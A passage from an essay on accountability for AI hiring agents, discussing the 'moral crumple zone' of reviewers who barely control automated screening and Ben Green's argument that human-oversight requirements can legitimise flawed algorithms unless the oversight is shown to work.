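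Accountability also requires that the responsible person has some control. The recruiter who advanced the 15% of applicants her AI agent approved would be easy to blame for a wrongful rejection, but she had not looked at the people it rejected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. In such cases, naming a reviewer can protect the employer and the software company more than the applicant.

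Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a related objection in a 2022 paper on government algorithms. He argued that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools, and that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. Before buying a tool, an employer could do something similar by giving its recruiters past applications with planted errors, at their normal workload, and counting how many they catch.
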